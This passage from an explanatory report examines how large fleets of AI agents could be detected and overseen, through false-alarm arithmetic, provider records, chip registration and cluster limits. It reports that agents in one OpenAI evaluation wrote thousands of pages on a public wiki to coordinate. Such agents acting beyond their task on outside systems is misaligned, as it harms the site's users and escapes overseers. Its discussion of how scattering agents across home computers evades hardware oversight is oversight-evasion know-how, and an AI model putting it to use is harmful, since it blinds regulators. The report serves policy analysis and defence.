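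People also struggle to identify AI text from single messages. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) reports that they can tell it from human text only 50 to 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. In the paper's own simulations, 80 agents arguing against the prevailing side raised the share of opposing views by 12.5 per cent on abortion and 33.2 per cent on capitalism. Each message looked ordinary, and the effect was visible only in the overall distribution of opinions.

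AI personas may also be detectable by their unusual consistency. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) gave four small models eight political personas and had each model, in each persona, write two types of reply to 180 Reddit discussions, for a total of 11,520 replies. The whole process could run on consumer hardware. A score for how well each persona kept to its assigned politics typically varied by only about 6 per cent of its average across topics, models and types of reply. Olejnik suggests that investigators could look for accounts whose views and manner stay unusually stable across subjects.

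The experiment doesn't show how well this would work. It didn't score people, and a person with strong political views may be just as consistent. One of the four models under test also scored all the replies, including its own.

Agents with a common purpose leave a visible pattern only where enough of them act in the same place. Ten thousand agents that promote one product on one website share a topic and probably a schedule. If each instead checks invoices for a different small firm, they may have nothing in common that any single website or firm could detect.

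### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. The share of alarms that are correct is:

**correct share = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)**

Here *b* is the share of accounts that agents run, *d* is the share of those accounts that the detector flags, and *f* is the share of genuine accounts that it flags.

Suppose a social network has 100 million accounts and one operator's agents run 10,000 of them. A detector catches 95 per cent of the agents' accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine ones. It therefore flags 9,500 agent accounts and about a million genuine ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. At five minutes per flagged account, staff would need more than 80,000 hours to review them all. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine account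 in 10,500.

An alarm is more likely to be correct when a detector looks for groups of accounts that act alike rather than individual accounts. Suppose the network contains 20,000 genuine groups, such as fan clubs and political campaigns, and 100 that belong to the operator. A detector that catches 80 of the operator's groups and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the genuine ones raises 280 alarms, of which 29 per cent are correct.

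A second, unrelated clue helps even more. If half of the operator's groups use one payment card for many accounts and only 1 per cent of genuine groups do, checking payment cards leaves about 40 of the operator's groups and two genuine ones. About 95 per cent of the alarms are then correct, but the network misses 60 of the operator's 100 groups. This also assumes that the two clues are unrelated among genuine groups. The staff of one company may well keep the same hours and share a card, so there would probably be more than two false alarms.

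Companies that hold payment and login records can identify an operation with much more confidence than researchers who see only public posts. This limitation is serious for researchers because coordination is not always a sign of manipulation, as *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes. Genuine protests, for example, often come in sudden bursts. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that people could discredit their opponents by falsely accusing them of being bots.

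### Operations that observers have found

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) describes the clearest case of a provider linking many accounts. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, so they could train their own models on the answers. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

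Many of the prompts would have looked harmless individually, but tens of thousands of variations on similar prompts, all aimed at the same few abilities, stood out. The accounts that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek also acted in sync and shared payment methods. Technical details attached to the requests helped Anthropic identify who was behind each campaign, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity.

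Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Thousands of unrelated customers would be unlikely to switch together, so the change is good evidence of a single operator. However, all the figures and attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with the three companies and has long supported restrictions on chip exports to China.

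The number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of agents. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account. About 120 agents, each making one call a minute, could produce all of that traffic in three months.

The second case is models that people run themselves. Security researchers at SentinelLABS worked with Censys, an internet-scanning company, to find computers running Ollama, a popular program for using open-weight models. *Silent Brothers*, the SentinelLABS report, counts 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. In its coverage of the survey, The Hacker News (2026) put China's share at a little over 30 per cent.

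Most of the hosts appeared only intermittently, and 36 per cent appeared in a single observation. Some of these may be the same home computers under new internet addresses. A core of about 23,000 hosts accounted for most of the activity. Nearly half of all hosts had models set up to use tools, which agents need to do, and about 5,000 capable hosts were available 87 per cent of the time.

Even those 5,000 hosts are a modest amount of hardware for running agents. If each ran one agent, together they would match about 17 of the eight-chip servers in the earlier comparison, each of which could run 296 agents on a small model. Nothing in the survey suggests that the hosts worked together, either. It counted computers with a model available, and most of their owners were probably running chatbots or experiments.

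The scan could find only hosts that anyone on the internet could reach. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so the scan missed computers whose owners hadn't changed that setting. SentinelLABS also couldn't classify the network behind 16 to 19 per cent of the hosts it found, depending on the method.

In the third case, agents in one of OpenAI's evaluations wrote thousands of pages on a public wiki for German-speaking software developers between 24 May and 2 July 2026, and used it to coordinate. OpenAI acknowledged this in early September, after journalists had reported it. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026), a study from outside OpenAI, used the wiki's records to estimate how many runs of the evaluation had taken part.

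The saved edits contained 3,103 user names, and the server's request log contained 7,254. The evaluation gave each run a date marker, which agents repeated in their text, and these markers suggest there were about 876 runs. Other methods give roughly 800 to 1,400. An observer counting user names would therefore have overestimated the number of runs several times over.

It was obvious from the records that the agents shared a task, because within a day they had settled on similar ways of writing to one another. The records couldn't show what caused the coordination. Lütje also couldn't find a reliable link between coordination and progress on the task, although the records don't include the agents' final scores.

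There is less evidence of hostile swarms that run with little human help. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper about the risks for Africa, says that the parts of such a system already exist but that nobody has yet proved that fully autonomous swarms are widely used. It also warns against calling every campaign with AI-written text a swarm, since people may still be running the accounts.

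Someone noticed each of these operations, so the cases can't show what share goes unnoticed. Two observers with independent lists could roughly estimate the total. If one company finds 30 operations, another finds 20, and 10 are on both lists, the total is about 30 × 20 ÷ 10 = 60. The two companies have found 40 between them and missed about 20. The true number would be higher if some operations are hard for both to see. Anthropic mentions that partners saw some of the same activity, but it gives no figures for such an estimate.

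### Rules that apply to training

Existing rules depend little on how many agents an actor runs. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A United States executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A voluntary British code uses similar benchmarks. According to Ansari, none of these thresholds covers inference. The European presumption applies to a model trained above the threshold whether its developer runs ten copies or ten million.

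Regulators couldn't simply apply the training threshold of 10²⁵ operations to inference. In the earlier worked example, each agent uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per round. If 10,000 such agents each completed a round every 30 seconds, they would take about eight months to reach the threshold together. A regulator would have to add up their computing across every site for that whole period.

Ansari finds that providers already have the basic technology for 15 of the 20 oversight methods. Thirteen methods are adequate against a user with few resources, and three are adequate against a user with the resources of a state. None is adequate against a state that runs models on its own hardware, because nearly all depend on a provider's cooperation. These are one researcher's judgements. A second person checked the technology ratings for seven methods and agreed on five.

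### Proposals for watching the hardware

| Proposal | Status | Does it assume concentrated hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies identify their customers | The US Commerce Department proposed a rule for foreign customers in January 2024; Ansari still treats compulsory checks as a proposal | Yes, since it covers only hardware for rent |
| Owners register AI chips | A proposal; the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, deals with the location of exported chips | Partly, since it could follow data centre chips to small sites but would leave out ordinary computers |
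| Governments limit or monitor clusters above a set size | A draft treaty by researchers, published in November 2025 | Yes |

Under customer identification, cloud companies would check who their customers are, keep records and cut off those who break the rules, much as banks do. The idea began with training, where a few large customers rent chips for months, but inference involves enormous numbers of small requests, most of them sent by software. Ansari notes that current providers confirm that a request belongs to an account but don't fully check who is behind it.

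Providers could limit the work by checking only large customers. At the daily costs per agent in the earlier small-company example, checking customers who spend more than $10,000 a day would cover fleets larger than about 580 agents on Kimi K2.6 or 116 on Claude Opus 4.7, and would affect few other customers.

Anthropic's case shows that such a threshold is useful only if the provider has already worked out which accounts belong together. If each exchange had cost 6 cents, as a call to Opus 4.7 does in the example, the 16 million exchanges would have cost almost $1 million, but the average account would have spent only about $40.

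Chip registration would give a government a list of who owns advanced AI chips and perhaps where they are. Unlike a search for large buildings, it could account for chips spread across many small server rooms. It would show how much computing capacity an owner has, but not what the owner runs. Extending it to gaming cards and laptops would mean registering the property of hundreds of millions of people.

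**Cluster-size limits** depend most on how concentrated an operation is. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would allow clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, enough for DeepSeek-V3 and at most 86 agents with contexts of 100,000 tokens. This limit would restrict the number of agents and the size of the largest model at each unmonitored site, but not the total number of agents across all sites. The number of agents that could run under the limit would also grow every year as models became more efficient, unless governments kept lowering the limit.

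### Privacy, cost and misuse

The main objection to monitoring inference is that it intrudes on the privacy of the people using the model. Their requests may contain someone's medical history or a lawyer's notes on a case, whereas a training run reveals what a company is building. Ansari compares the legal problem to surveillance of communications and considers it unsettled whether existing privacy laws would allow monitoring detailed enough to be effective.

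One reply is that providers could report only token counts, timing and links between accounts, without giving regulators the text. Schroeder and colleagues favour a similar approach for social networks, in which investigators would check whether accounts are genuine and independent without having to decide which opinions are true. Secure hardware could also confirm which model ran without exposing the user's request, although no provider in Ansari's comparison yet offers this with its standard models.

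These replies answer only part of the objection. Timing and links between accounts can show who belongs to a political group, even if nobody reads what its members write. A government could therefore use a system designed to find hostile agents to identify protesters. Schroeder and colleagues accept that risk and call for audits and public reporting. They also warn that governments could use badly designed rules to punish selected companies.

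Monitoring is also expensive, and the burden falls partly on people who have done nothing suspicious. A start-up may wait days for an identity check that a large company's lawyers can handle in an afternoon. Supporters reply that providers already count tokens and keep logs for their own purposes, so the extra cost should be modest if the checks begin at a high level of use. That argument is convincing for token counts but weaker for false alarms, which take staff time to investigate.

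Governments also have different amounts of influence. A user in one country may send a request to a company in a second, which runs it in a data centre in a third. Countries with few data centres have little say over training but can set conditions on their residents' use of AI. Ansari argues that rules on inference may be the only practical kind for these countries.

### How much spreading out hides

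The argument that spreading out defeats hardware-based oversight is strong for small models. Anyone can download the weights, and a model on a home computer sends no usage records to a provider. SentinelLABS found such models on thousands of networks that no single company controls, and concluded that nobody could switch them all off centrally. Registering data centre chips or limiting clusters would not affect these models.

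The case is much weaker for large models. If an operator splits a large model across home computers, the agents will be very slow and fail often, for the reasons given in the section on separate devices. An operator who wants 10,000 capable agents at a useful speed therefore needs either data centre chips or a provider's model, and both leave business records. Those records may be spread among several companies, none of which sees the whole operation, but an investigator can ask for them.

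The opposing view, that large operations stay visible because of their costs and behaviour, is right about many of the operations that worry governments most. Agents that try to sway an election or break into many companies have to act on other people's systems. Those systems keep logs, so someone can compare the agents' actions wherever the agents run. Anthropic linked its opponents' accounts without needing any information about their hardware.

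But a trace in a log is of little use if nobody examines it in time. OpenAI's agents used the public wiki for more than five weeks, and the company took about two more months to acknowledge it. A short attack could be over before anyone linked the accounts to each other. Behaviour also reveals little about agents that work privately, for example by writing software or analysing documents on their owner's machines. Hardware is almost the only outside sign of that kind of work, and it disappears if a small model on ordinary computers is good enough.

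Scattering agents over home computers currently means giving up a lot of ability, because even the best small models failed most of the computer-operations tasks described earlier. As small models improve, that loss shrinks, and people can do more kinds of work on hardware that would not stand out in any register or power-meter reading. Services that agents act on would still have their logs, but would have to rely on them more.
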